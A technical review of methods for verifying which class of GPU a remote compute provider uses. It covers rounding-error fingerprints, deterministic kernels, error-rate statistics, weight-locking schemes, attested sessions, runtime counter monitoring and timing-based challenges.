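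In tests by Cooper and colleagues, changing the batch altered the text of up to 25% of answers on the same GPU. Across three GPU architectures, the text differed for 31–100% of problems, depending on the model and problem set. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a different GPU, but a pattern across many answers can be strong evidence.

Long prompts may avoid the effect of batch size. Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the processing of prompts above about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the library uses the same kernel for all very large matrices. The effect remained when the model generated new tokens one at a time. A verifier could therefore send a long prompt and use only the scores for the first token of the answer, which come from processing the prompt. This would need testing on each service, because the 4,000-token threshold was found with particular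 models and software.

### What deterministic inference removes

Developers who need to test or audit a model also want it to give the same answer every time. Since 2025 they have built several systems for this, which affect fingerprinting in different ways.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that kernels from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%. According to *Vosti* (2026), two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes. Both modes still produced mismatched logits in tests that varied other conditions, such as how the server divided long prompts and whether it reused earlier work.

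These kernels should make a GPU's class easier to identify because they remove much of the noise from other customers' requests, but their results still depend on the GPU's architecture.

ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, removes part of the signal by changing how a GPU computes a model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. It uses the GPU's ordinary fused multiply-add instructions, which follow a common standard, instead of tensor cores, whose rounding varies by generation. It also fixes the order of additions based only on the matrices' shapes, so the number of SMs no longer affects the result. The A100, L40S and H100 produced identical bits in all seven test multiplications.

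One experiment compared whole models under ReproFuse and LayerCast, an earlier method that uses 32-bit arithmetic but leaves the choice of kernel to NVIDIA's library.

| Method | Problems with different text on at least two of the GPUs | Same score gap on A100 and L40S | Same score gap on H100 and another GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | 31–100% | Not reported | Not reported |
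| LayerCast | 0–0.51% | 4.0% of tokens | 2.3% of tokens |
| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% | 98.4% of tokens | 9.6% of tokens |

The score gap is the difference between the model's two highest scores for the next token. LayerCast and ReproFuse would each defeat a fingerprint that relies on text alone, since with either one the GPUs almost always produce the same text. A verifier who receives precise scores could still see differences under LayerCast. Under ReproFuse, the A100 and the L40S are almost indistinguishable, but the H100 can still be told apart because its attention kernel adds numbers differently. This difference is typically about 8,000 times smaller than with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and a service could hide it by rounding its scores to four decimal places.

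Few providers have a commercial reason to give up tensor cores. Without them, the H100 loses its main advantage, and ReproFuse ran most layers faster on the cheaper L40S than on the H100. Giving them up also affects only fingerprints that a verifier reads from a service's normal output. A customer who can run a test program on the GPU can still choose kernels that reveal its arithmetic, and timing and memory tests do not depend on how the model rounds.

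### Weak results inside a good average

Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.9% on their 18-way test, but the perfect BF16 results raise that average. Accuracy on the nine FP16 combinations ranged from 64% to 74%, and a customer whose provider uses FP16 should expect results in that range if they need to identify the whole combination.

Most customers care only about the GPU, and the classifier that ignored software settings and distinguished only the L40 from the A40 was right 98.5% of the time. This does not show that merging the software labels would improve the FP16 figures, because the 16-way classifier already scored 99.1% before merging, and the L40 and A40 have different architectures.

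In a smaller experiment with FP16 and one attention kernel, the method separated an A100 from an RTX A6000 every time, so the errors in the 18-way test may mostly be confusions between attention kernels on the same GPU.

The perfect score for image classifiers, which the researchers measured on their training images, also doesn't establish whether the fingerprint would still work if the server's driver or batch size changed. Either could change before a verifier sends the same images again.

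### Too few GPUs

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs, each a different product. They report 100% accuracy in matching 358 sets of delay measurements to the right GPU. Each set came from a single streaming multiprocessor (SM), with 170 from one RTX 5090 and 188 from one RTX PRO 6000. The classifier gave each SM the label of its closest match among the other SMs, and neighbours on the same chip were usually allowed as matches. The result therefore shows that SMs on one chip resemble each other, but not that a second RTX 5090 would resemble the first.

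A researcher who tests only one GPU per product cannot tell which traits belong to the class and which vary from chip to chip, as the B200's even split of SMs does. The comparison of memory layouts is also an easy test, because its three GPUs, the V100, H200 and B200, are from different generations.

Monfared and colleagues leave error rates and the choice of thresholds to future work. They ran their hash and squaring puzzles on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, and their matrix and memory tests on an H100. No test has published results from both GPUs, so there is no direct measure of how well any of them separates two GPU models. They rely on earlier work for evidence that an arithmetic fingerprint identifies a GPU's class.

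Clifford and colleagues tested many more products and estimate an error rate of 5% for the arithmetic fingerprint. Their much lower figure for the clock fingerprint seems to describe how reliably a GPU reproduces its own count. It is weak evidence about false acceptances, since two different products can both reproduce the same count perfectly. The researchers say they would need a large experiment on diverse hardware to estimate how much information the clock count carries. They also expect driver updates, small chip revisions and ageing hardware to cause problems in large deployments.

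### What a proper test would need

A convincing study would enrol some GPUs of each class and test others. It would include GPUs from several providers and production batches, because cards from one server may share traits that are not typical of the product. It would run each GPU with several driver and library versions, idle and under load. It would also include products that are likely to be confused, such as the A40 and the RTX A6000, and products from classes the verifier had never enrolled, to see whether the test rejects them or assigns them to the nearest known class.

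Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the test results. If they choose it afterwards, they can place it wherever it separates the GPUs they tested, and the error rates will look better than they would on new GPUs. They should also report errors for each pair of products, because a good average can include a pair that the test never separates.

The number of GPUs limits how rare an error the study can detect. If a fraction *p* of GPUs would give a wrong verdict, the chance that a study of *k* randomly chosen GPUs finds at least one is

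1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of an AI company's records are false, an auditor who samples 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The same arithmetic applies to testing GPUs. If 1% of genuine H100s would fail a test, a study of 30 H100s has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure, while a study of 300 has a 95% chance. If only 0.1% would fail, researchers would need to test about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance. Measuring one GPU thousands of times shows only how much that GPU varies, so it can't replace testing many GPUs.

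### Why most alarms can be false

Even a test with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 machines, 50 of which contain the wrong class of GPU, with a test that detects 98% of wrong GPUs and falsely rejects 1% of right ones. The test will flag 49 of the 50 machines with the wrong class, but also about 100 of the 9,950 machines with the right one. Only about a third of the alarms are correct, so the verifier should not cancel a contract or accuse an operator based on one failed test.

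The same test would be much more useful on a marketplace where fraud is common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 machines had the wrong GPU, the verifier would get 1,960 true alarms and only 80 false ones. A verifier therefore needs to estimate how many machines have the wrong GPU, in addition to knowing the test's published accuracy, to judge how far to trust an alarm.

Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent, meaning that a failure the first time does not make a failure the second time more likely. The verifier can test the flagged machines again and act only on those that fail twice. The outcome depends on what caused the false alarms:

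| Stage | Wrong machines flagged | Honest machines flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After one test | 49 | About 100 |
| After two tests, with independent errors | 48 | About 1 |
| After two tests, if a new driver caused half the false alarms | 48 | About 50 |

In the last case, the second test removes nearly all the false alarms caused by random noise. The machines with the new driver fail every retest because the verifier is comparing them with an outdated record.

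Timing tests have some random errors, caused for example by other work on the GPU, and repeating the test can reduce them. Arithmetic tests have fewer random errors. Cankaya found that, with a few exceptions, GPUs of the same model produce identical bits when the software, input and batch size are the same, so repeating an arithmetic test under the same conditions usually gives the same result, even if it is wrong.

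Missed detections can be systematic too. If the 50 wrong machines were RTX 2080 Tis rented out as RTX 8000s, the border images would fail to detect them no matter how often the verifier repeated the test. A single test that required more than 11 GB of memory would be more useful than any number of repeats. To check a suspected false alarm, the verifier can install the machine's driver and library versions on its reference GPU and compare the two GPUs again.

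## Whether the fingerprint covers the workload or only the test

A seller could keep one genuine H200 to answer a verifier's tests while running customers' jobs on cheaper GPUs. The test results would not show where those jobs ran. A seller could also start a job on the right GPU, pass the test, and move the job to a different GPU an hour later. Lower error rates would not help in either case, because the test already correctly identifies the GPU that runs it.

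The verifier therefore needs something that joins the fingerprint to the paid work. Researchers and one company have proposed four ways to do this.

| Method | What the fingerprint is joined to | When the link applies |
|---|---|---|
| Read it from the job's outputs | The answers that the verifier examines | Whenever the GPU produces one of those answers |
| Derive a key from it | The stored weights of a model | Each time a machine loads the model |
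| Mix it into a challenge | Data that the verifier placed in the GPU's memory | At the moment of each challenge |
| Use a timed test to set up a session key | An encrypted session with the GPU | Until the session ends |

### Checking the job's own output

A fingerprint is tied most directly to the workload when it comes from rounding errors in the results the customer receives, such as the model scores that Zhang and colleagues used, because the test and the work are then the same computation. If the provider later moves the job to another class of GPU, the new results contain that GPU's rounding errors, and a verifier who keeps checking may notice.

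The fingerprint covers only the answers that the verifier checks. A request for random words looks unlike ordinary traffic, so a provider could send it to a better GPU than other requests. A verifier can avoid this by checking a random sample of ordinary requests, chosen after the provider has answered them. If 10% of the answers came from cheaper GPUs, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one, but the verifier would still have to recognise it. A classifier that pools many answers could miss a small share from another GPU, so exact recomputation would suit these spot checks better.

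### Locking a model to a class of GPU

A model's owner can use a fingerprint to make stolen weights unusable on the wrong hardware, which Clifford and colleagues call hard locking. The owner measures the fingerprint of an authorised GPU, scrambles the weights with a key derived from it, and stores only the scrambled copy. When an authorised machine loads the model, it measures its own fingerprint, derives the same key, and unscrambles the weights, whereas a GPU with a different fingerprint derives the wrong key.

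They also describe soft locking, which uses no fingerprint. It relies on differences in what chips can do efficiently, such as skipping zero weights or calculating in a particular low-precision format. The owner retrains the model so that it loses accuracy when converted to a form that suits unauthorised hardware. One image classifier scored 89% in its authorised form but 22% after 5% of its weights were removed.

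A thief can get around a soft lock by imitating the missing hardware feature in software, though this roughly halved the speed of a language model on an RTX A6000. Retraining can also undo some locks. About five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy of image classifiers locked against the removal of half their weights. Soft locking therefore discourages the use of some hardware but does not identify the GPU.

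Hard locking aims to make the model useless without the right fingerprint. Clifford and colleagues look for three properties in a scrambling method:

- **Destruction:** the model does no better than random guessing if its weights are still scrambled, or if someone restores them with the wrong key.
- **Encryption:** the scrambled weights give away nothing useful about the originals, so a thief has to guess the fingerprint.
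- **Indistinguishability:** weights restored with the wrong key have the same overall statistics as the real ones, so a thief has to run the model to find out whether a guess is right.

They compare three methods:

| Method | Destruction | Encryption | Indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parameter shuffling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pre-transformed AES | Yes | Yes | Yes |

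The owner hashes the fingerprint with SHA-256 and uses the result as the key for AES, a standard cipher. Decrypting with the wrong key gives evenly spread random values, whereas a model's real weights often follow a bell curve. A thief can therefore reject a wrong guess by checking the distribution of the decrypted values, without running the model.

Parameter shuffling uses the fingerprint as the seed for a random reordering of the weights. Every order contains the same values, so their distribution doesn't reveal the right one. The values remain visible, so the method is not full encryption. The number of possible orders for ten million weights has tens of millions of digits, so a thief would find it much quicker to guess the fingerprint than to search for the right order directly.

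Pre-transformed AES spreads the weights evenly before encrypting them. If the weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the owner replaces each weight *X* with

*Y* = ½ [1 + erf((*X* − μ) / (σ√2))]

where erf is a standard mathematical function. *Y* is the proportion of the bell curve that lies below *X*. A weight equal to the mean becomes 0.5, and a weight one standard deviation above it becomes about 0.84. The owner encrypts the *Y* values and stores the rule for reversing the formula alongside them. Decryption with the wrong key again gives evenly spread values, but the rule turns these into a realistic bell curve.

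Real weights do not follow the curve exactly. For a few extreme weights, *Y* rounded to 0 or 1. The reverse rule turned these values into infinity, which destroyed the model. Clifford and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a lookup table based on the actual distribution of the weights. The table is small for 16-bit weights because they have only 65,536 possible values.

In tests of all three methods on a small image classifier, the right fingerprint restored the model's 95.4% accuracy every time. A wrong one left it at 10%, which is chance for its ten categories.

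### How hard a class fingerprint is to guess

The clock fingerprint is a five-digit hexadecimal number, so it has 16⁵ = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible values. Clifford and colleagues measured how much processor time each guess takes on their small model. A thief who tried every value would need:

- AES: 0.3 seconds × 2²⁰ ≈ 315,000 seconds, or about 4 days
- Parameter shuffling: 2.7 seconds × 2²⁰ ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or about 33 days
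- Pre-transformed AES: 1.3 seconds × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.4 million seconds, or about 16 days

On average, the thief would find the right value halfway through the search. The work is also easy to divide among processors, and a hundred of them could finish the longest search in about eight hours.

Most of the million values do not belong to any known GPU. The published lists of clock fingerprints contain 12 single values, a range of 32 values for the P100 and a range of 768 for the GTX 1080 Ti. Trying all 812 would take 4 to 37 minutes, depending on the scrambling method. If the thief could rule out the P100 and the GTX 1080 Ti, the two oldest GPUs, trying the remaining 12 values would take at most 32 seconds.

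Entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. For *N* equally likely values, it is log₂ *N* bits. The clock fingerprint's 20 bits are therefore an upper limit on its entropy, which it would reach only if every possible value were equally likely. Twelve equally likely values have an entropy of about 3.6 bits.

Hashing a fingerprint makes it longer but not harder to guess. The arithmetic fingerprint is a 256-bit string, but the published list contains only 27 different strings, so it has less than 5 bits of entropy. Clifford and colleagues expect the clock fingerprint to have enough entropy to be useful, although they could not estimate it. That seems optimistic for any fingerprint of a device class, because the number of classes limits the entropy. Even a thousand combinations of GPU and software would provide only about 10 bits. A thief can also rent one GPU of the right class and measure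 the fingerprint directly.

Each guess takes more processor time with a larger model. A language model with 7 billion weights has about 700 times as many as the test model. If the time grew in proportion, each guess against pre-transformed AES would take about 15 minutes of processor time. Trying all 2²⁰ values would take 30 years, but the 12 known ones would take only three hours. Clifford and colleagues expect the time to grow faster than this, because a thief has to run the larger model to test each guess. The authorised user also has to restore the weights, but only once each time the model loads.

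Clifford and colleagues also consider a fingerprint that would be practically impossible to guess. When a chip powers on, the cells of its fast memory settle into a pattern of zeros and ones that depends on tiny manufacturing variations. Earlier researchers found that this pattern could provide more than 256 bits of entropy on NVIDIA GPUs. Some cells change between starts, so the machine needs an error-correcting method to get the same key each time. But this fingerprint ties the model to one chip. Clifford and colleagues suggest that choosing different memory cells could tie it to a whole class instead. However, any pattern shared by the whole class would bring back the original problem, since anyone with a GPU of that class could read it.

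### What the lock does after loading

Hard locking controls where a model can load, but it has no further effect once the weights are in memory. The scrambled file will not work on another class of GPU, but an operator who can copy the restored weights from memory can run them on any suitable GPU. Clifford and colleagues do not try to prevent this, though a dishonest reseller may well have the one authorised GPU needed to restore the weights.

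The lock also gives a remote customer no evidence of which GPU produced the answers, because correct answers from a locked model show only that someone restored the weights.

Software updates can cause the opposite problem, locking out an honest user whose GPU has not changed, because the arithmetic fingerprint changes with some versions of PyTorch. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating small variations in hardware, but a lock that accepts more fingerprints is easier to open by guessing.

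### Mixing the fingerprint into a challenge

Monfared and colleagues propose adding an arithmetic fingerprint to their residency test, which checks whether a GPU can quickly read a large block of random data from its own memory. The GPU first runs the arithmetic test of Clifford and colleagues, with its fixed layers and input. It collects the rounding differences in a list, *E*, and computes

*R*_GPU = BLAKE2b(encode(*E*))

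BLAKE2b is a cryptographic hash function, and "encode" turns the list into bytes. The GPU then uses *R*_GPU as a key to generate a pseudorandom mask for each block *j* of the stored data, which they call CHAL:

CHAL_GPU[*j*] = CHAL[*j*] ⊕ mask*ⱼ*

The operation ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. The GPU computes its answer to the challenge from the masked data. A machine with the wrong *R*_GPU would have the wrong masks and return the wrong answer. Applying the masks also forces the machine to read the whole block.

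The weakness is that the layers and the input never change. GPUs of the same class running the same software produce the same *E* every time, so *R*_GPU is a constant. A prover who has learned this constant can use it on a different machine, because computing the masks requires no special arithmetic hardware. The verifier's fresh random value changes the final answer but not *R*_GPU. A correct answer therefore proves that the prover knows the constant, but not that a GPU of the right class has just computed it.

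Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is "not a secure binding" and offer it as an additional link between the memory test and the GPU's architecture. They do not report what happens when a GPU of the wrong class tries to answer a masked challenge.

A verifier could improve the scheme by generating a new input from each challenge. *E* would then change every time, and the verifier could compute the expected value on a reference GPU. This would work only if the two GPUs produced bit-identical results.

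Even then, the test would not cover the customer's job. Monfared and colleagues intend the fingerprint to show that the GPU ran the correct model as well as the correct class of hardware, but the formula for *R*_GPU doesn't include the customer's model or data. To cover the job, the verifier would have to use the customer's model and inputs, which amounts to checking the job's output.

### An idle GPU passes most easily

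The verifier sends the residency test at an unpredictable time, so the prover has to keep the data ready. Each pass shows only that a machine could answer at that moment. If the paid job has moved elsewhere, the original GPU has more free memory and processing time, which makes the test easier to pass.

Running a language model slowed the puzzles of Monfared and colleagues, so a customer has reason to suspect that a paid job has moved if the GPU responds too quickly. In principle, the customer could look for the delay that the job should cause. But an unrelated job of similar size might cause a similar delay, so this would be weak evidence that the GPU was running the customer's model.

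### Sending the job to the GPU that passed

A verifier can link the test to the job by sending the work through an encrypted session that only the tested GPU can join. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for the A100. It relies on a timed test instead of a manufacturer's key in the GPU.

The verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an SGX enclave (a protected area of an Intel processor) that a remote customer can check first. The enclave sends the GPU a test program and a fresh challenge. The program computes a checksum over its own code, reading the code in an order that depends on the challenge. If someone has altered the program, the checksum will be wrong or arrive late.

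The program occupies the whole GPU to leave no room for other work. It runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 SMs and gives each thread 32 registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. This uses all 65,536 registers in each SM.

The unmodified program took an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one no-op instruction to the program's main loop, every run exceeded the limit, though the fastest, at 0.4966 seconds, did so by only 0.2 milliseconds. They estimate that an unmodified program would exceed the limit about 0.5% of the time, in which case the enclave restarts the test.

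The checksum then helps the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key:

1. The enclave picks a secret number *a* and computes *gᵃ* mod *p*, where *g* and *p* are public numbers. It hashes the result twice and sends the final hash to the GPU as the challenge.
2. The GPU computes the checksum *c* and combines it with a random number. It hashes the combination three times and returns the final hash, with an authentication code that uses *c* as its key.
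3. The enclave checks the time, the checksum and the code.
4. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and computes *gᵇ* mod *p*. The two sides then exchange *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* and reveal the earlier hashes, so each can check that the messages came from the same partner.
5. Both compute *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, which becomes the session key.

An eavesdropper who sees the challenge could eventually calculate *c*, but the method assumes that only the tested GPU can do so before the time limit. Anyone else would learn *c* too late to forge the GPU's reply. Ivanov and colleagues used an automated proof tool to confirm that the key stays secret under this assumption.

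From then on, the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with the session key. The test program checks a hash of the customer's kernel and launches the kernel itself, so nobody can substitute another one in between. If an operator forwarded the encrypted job to a different GPU, that GPU would not have the key. The H100's encrypted sessions create the same kind of link but rely on a manufacturer's signature instead of a timed test.

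### The limits of SAGE

The protection ends when the customer's computation finishes, and the GPU must pass a new test before it runs another kernel. Each new test could be slow, because the enclave has to calculate the correct checksum to compare with the GPU's. For a test that took the GPU half a second, this calculation took 102 seconds on the Intel server. The enclave chooses its own challenges, so it could calculate some checksums in advance.

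Customers would also have to adapt their software, because SAGE requires kernels that fill the GPU. If a kernel left part of the GPU idle, malicious code could run there at the same time. Ivanov and colleagues list support for frameworks such as TensorFlow, which divide their work between the CPU and the GPU, as an open problem.

Ivanov and colleagues got their most precise timing result from a simplified version of the test. The full version rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, which helps to reveal an altered copy of the program running from another part of memory. But the GPU then has to wait for new instructions and reaches only 75% of its peak speed, and extra instructions could run undetected in that idle time. Another version kept the GPU fully busy, but the enclave needed 39 minutes to calculate the answer. Ivanov and colleagues believe that GPU manufacturers, who know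 the hardware in detail, could solve this problem.

SAGE's main limitation for a customer who wants to know the GPU's class is that the verifier must already know the GPU's model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed. SAGE protects against a remote attacker who controls the machine's software, but not against an owner who installs different hardware. A slower GPU should miss the time limit, but a faster one might meet it, and Ivanov and colleagues did not test the system on other classes. SAGE shows how to keep a job on a GPU that has passed a test, but the verifier would need other evidence of the GPU's class.

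### GraVal

Chutes, a company that runs AI models on GPUs owned by anonymous operators called miners, uses a similar idea commercially. Its *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) refers to the company's GPU test as `graval-priv`, or GraVal. Chutes keeps the code secret, so its own descriptions are the main source on how the test works.

According to Chutes, the GPU performs a series of matrix multiplications and returns diagonal slices of the matrices. This greatly reduces data transfer, since a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries but only 10,000 on its main diagonal. The time taken and the pattern of memory access indicate the GPU's speed and amount of memory, which should reveal a miner who claims to have a more powerful GPU than they do. The test works on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

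The process also creates a 256-bit AES key from a random challenge and the GPU's UUID, a number that identifies the individual GPU. Chutes' central server gives the machine a temporary key for encrypted communication only after it passes its start-up checks. This links the test to the channel that later carries customers' requests.

The strength of this link is hard to judge from the outside. Software on the machine can read a UUID, so the UUID is not secret and the key's security must depend on other parts of the process. The key's length does not guarantee security, just as hashing a class fingerprint to 256 bits does not make it hard to guess. Chutes also gives no error rates for telling one GPU class from another.

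After start-up, the company keeps checking the software and the model. At random times, its server sends a machine a request to read part of the model's files and return a hash. Another component produces a hash for every token, which ties the output to the exact version of the model. Chutes removes miners who fail a check or do not respond.

These later checks establish which model is running, but not which GPU runs it. If a miner moved a job to a slower GPU and kept the same files and keys, the checks might still succeed. Chutes makes such a move harder by restricting outgoing network connections and blocking access to the running software. On ordinary machines, however, those restrictions are software running on hardware the miner controls.

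Chutes also has a more secure service that uses vendor-signed attestation. Agar says in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that the company checks attestation when a machine starts, when it joins the network, and whenever it receives a new workload. That last check has to show that the job is on the intended machine with the intended GPUs.

### Watching kernels while they run

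A verifier could also monitor the job itself instead of testing the GPU beforehand. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) does this with side-channel signals, which are indirect traces of a program's activity. It reads the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as executed instructions and memory reads, and compares the readings with a reference recorded while the same kernel ran under trusted conditions.

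The system adds a short burst of an uncommon memory operation before and after each kernel to mark where it starts and ends. It then correlates the new readings with the reference. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and the system raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested the system against four kinds of interference:

| Interference | GPU | Average detection rate | Average false alarm rate |
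|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to malicious code | V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping or disabling parts of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Accessing memory in a way that can flip stored bits | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Accessing memory in a way that slows other jobs | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Detecting skipped parts of a network could help customers, since a provider might save money by doing less work than promised. The method works less well on short kernels because the counters update too slowly. For some kernels the system collected fewer than 20 readings, and the false alarm rate reached 25% in one case. Other programs running on the same GPU also distort the signal. With another program running, similarity to the reference fell from 0.98 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

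ShadowScope's readings probably contain some evidence of the GPU's class, though ShadowScope does not try to identify it. On the V100, for example, the counter for executed instructions returns 80 values, one for each SM, so a reference recorded on a V100 would not match readings from a GPU with a different number of SMs. Nobody has tested how well complete traces separate GPU classes.

The more serious obstacle is that a dishonest provider who controls the host could send counter readings recorded on another GPU. Almusaddar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker cannot tamper with the counters or the process that collects them. Providers also often disable access to the counters because the readings can leak information about other customers' jobs.

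Almusaddar and colleagues propose moving the comparison into the GPU, which they estimate would slow programs by 4.6% on average. This would require new hardware from the manufacturer. If the GPU also signed each result, together with its device class and a fresh challenge, the evidence would cover the customer's kernels for as long as they ran.

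## How imitation on other hardware would be detected

An operator who gains from a wrong verdict may try to make one class of GPU pass as another. The simplest way is to change the model name reported by software on the rented machine, which anyone who controls that software can do. Monfared and colleagues warn that an operator with full control of the host can also reset, forge or suppress the GPU's activity counters. A verifier should therefore check the reported name against how the GPU behaves. Alpay and Alpay argue that a provider who bills for one GPU and supplies another should have to reproduce the first one's memory layout, not just its name.

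### A precedent from web browsers

Websites faced this problem earlier. A browser sends each site a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the browser and operating system, but an automated script can send any string. *Picasso* (Bursztein, Malyshev and colleagues, 2016) described a test that Google had tried out for checking whether the string was accurate.

The server sends the browser a random seed and a number of rounds. In each round, the browser uses the seed to choose a shape, a curve or some text, draws it on a hidden canvas, and hashes the picture together with the previous round's hash. Browsers, operating systems and graphics hardware draw edges and shadows slightly differently, and a single different pixel changes the final hash. Some drawings distinguish systems better than others. In an early trial, text gave every Windows and Mac device a result that never appeared on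 the other system, while one type of curve did so for only 14% of devices.

In February 2015, Google sent the test to 52 million clients. The test distinguished all eight common combinations of browser and operating system, but not all versions of the same browser. Google also used it to uncover two password-guessing attacks. The attackers' User-Agent strings named many browsers, but the drawings all matched PhantomJS, a browser for automated scripts, running on Linux in Amazon's cloud. In a separate comparison, an emulated iOS device and a real one drew the same challenge differently, even with identical software.

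The perfect score needs some caution because Bursztein and colleagues had no independent record of the clients' devices. They took the User-Agent string as the correct answer and counted only groups of at least 10,000 clients with the same string and drawing. They also used one seed for the whole deployment to limit the number of answers they had to store, so a client that had learned the right answer could have sent it again. The deployment therefore caught careless impostors but did not test the system against someone who had studied it.

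The design also assumes that nobody can write software that reproduces another device's drawings exactly. Researchers have now written software that exactly reproduces the matrix arithmetic of many GPUs.

### Software models of tensor and matrix cores

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, describe software that reproduces the arithmetic of the tensor cores in 11 NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 to the B200. They want to let scientists study rounding errors without needing every GPU. They build each model in a loop:

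1. They give the GPU inputs designed to reveal particular features, such as how many products it adds at once.
2. They write a software model with those features.
3. They run the model and the real GPU on ten million sets of inputs, mostly random, and compare the results.
4. If any results differ, a person works out why, corrects the model and adds similar cases to the tests. The loop then repeats until every result matches.

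The random inputs matter because a designed input can only reveal a feature that someone has thought of. Step 4 still needs an expert, and fully automating it is an open problem.

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, September 2026) extended the work to AMD's equivalent circuits. Its models of three generations of data-centre GPUs, including the MI100 and the MI300X, again matched the hardware on all ten million sets of inputs. The paper also corrected an earlier finding that the MI100 keeps only three extra binary digits when it lines up numbers for addition. For 16-bit inputs, the MI100 adds each small group of products exactly and rounds once at the end.

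The AMD MI100 and the NVIDIA V100 give different results for the sum 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻³⁰. The exact total is slightly more than halfway from 1 to the next 32-bit floating-point number, 1 + 2⁻²³, so the MI100 rounds up to that number. A V100 tensor core cuts off both small terms before adding and returns 1. An imitator of either chip would have to reproduce many such details.

Ten million matches are strong evidence, but they cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. If the circuit multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products, there are 256³², or about 10⁷⁷, possible inputs. A model that was wrong on three in ten million inputs like those tested would still have about a 5% chance of matching every time, so the tests cannot rule out an error rate that low. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes about 537 million of these 16-pair steps, so at that rate about 160 steps would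 be wrong. Later rounding might erase some of the errors, but any that survived would change a hash of the result. A large test could therefore catch an almost perfect imitation. However, an operator with a genuine GPU could look for the same errors and fix them, so a verifier should not count on finding any.

The models cover only the matrix circuits. To reproduce a whole language model's output, an operator would also have to copy the order in which the library combines partial sums and the arithmetic of every other kernel. That is a lot of work, but the library is software that someone can study and run elsewhere. A fingerprint based only on results therefore cannot prove which hardware produced them. A fixed test is even weaker, because a machine can store the answer instead of computing it.

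Verifiers could also use the models to calculate the expected answer to a small test without owning the GPU, or to search for inputs on which two device classes give different results.

### Setting a time limit

Imitating another GPU in software takes extra time. An operator cannot configure one GPU's matrix circuits to round like another's, so the imitation has to use general-purpose circuits and perform several operations for each one the original hardware does directly. A verifier can make imitation difficult by sending a fresh challenge and accepting only answers that arrive within a time limit.

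Clifford and colleagues measured how much slower a simple imitation ran on an RTX A6000. The GPU multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in 0.27 milliseconds with its built-in 8-bit integer arithmetic. Imitating that arithmetic with ordinary 32-bit operations took 0.95 milliseconds, about 3.5 times as long.

A verifier could not detect a difference of 0.68 milliseconds per product over a network, but it could ask for 1,000 products in one request. If the network adds 20 to 100 milliseconds to each reply, a GPU with the built-in arithmetic, which needs 270 milliseconds for the work, would answer in 290 to 370 milliseconds. The imitation, which needs 950 milliseconds, would answer in 970 to 1,050. A limit of 600 milliseconds would therefore separate the two.

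More generally, let *a* be the time for one built-in product, *b* the time for one imitated product, and *D*_min and *D*_max the shortest and longest network delays. A limit can separate the two when the slowest honest answer to *n* products arrives before the fastest imitation:

*na* + *D*_max < *nb* + *D*_min

With these figures, *n* must be greater than 80 / 0.68, or about 118. The last column of the table shows how much faster than the RTX A6000 another GPU would have to be to finish the imitation in time, if the verifier sets the strictest limit that still accepts every honest answer.

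| Products | Latest honest answer | Earliest imitated answer | Extra speed needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 127 ms | 115 ms | None |
| 1,000 | 370 ms | 970 ms | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 2,800 ms | 9,520 ms | 3.4 times |

Each product should depend on the previous one so that the operator cannot divide the work among several GPUs. The GPU should return only a hash of the final result to keep the transfer short.

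Monfared and colleagues account for network delay by subtracting a fixed amount from each measured time. This could give an operator close to the verifier extra time to compute. If the verifier subtracts 100 milliseconds but the real delay is only 20, the operator gains 80 milliseconds. That matters little in a ten-second test, but it could change the result of a short one.

The figures from Clifford and colleagues illustrate the method but can't be used directly as a time limit. Both timings come from the same GPU, so they don't compare two classes. Multiplying 8-bit integers is also exact, so every working GPU returns the same answer and only the timing can tell them apart. Imitating another tensor core's rounding would probably take longer, because the software would have to align and truncate each term separately. A skilled programmer might still find a faster method than any published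 one, so the verifier should leave a margin.

### A faster GPU can wait

With a limit of 600 milliseconds, the imitation would pass on a GPU about 1.6 times as fast as the RTX A6000 at ordinary arithmetic. A stricter limit or more products would raise that figure, but not above 3.5, the ratio between the two original timings.

A faster GPU that has the right circuits can do the work without imitation and wait before answering. Alpay and Alpay make the same point about using network delays to locate a GPU, where the host can add delay but cannot remove it. A time limit therefore sets a lower bound on the prover's speed but no upper bound.

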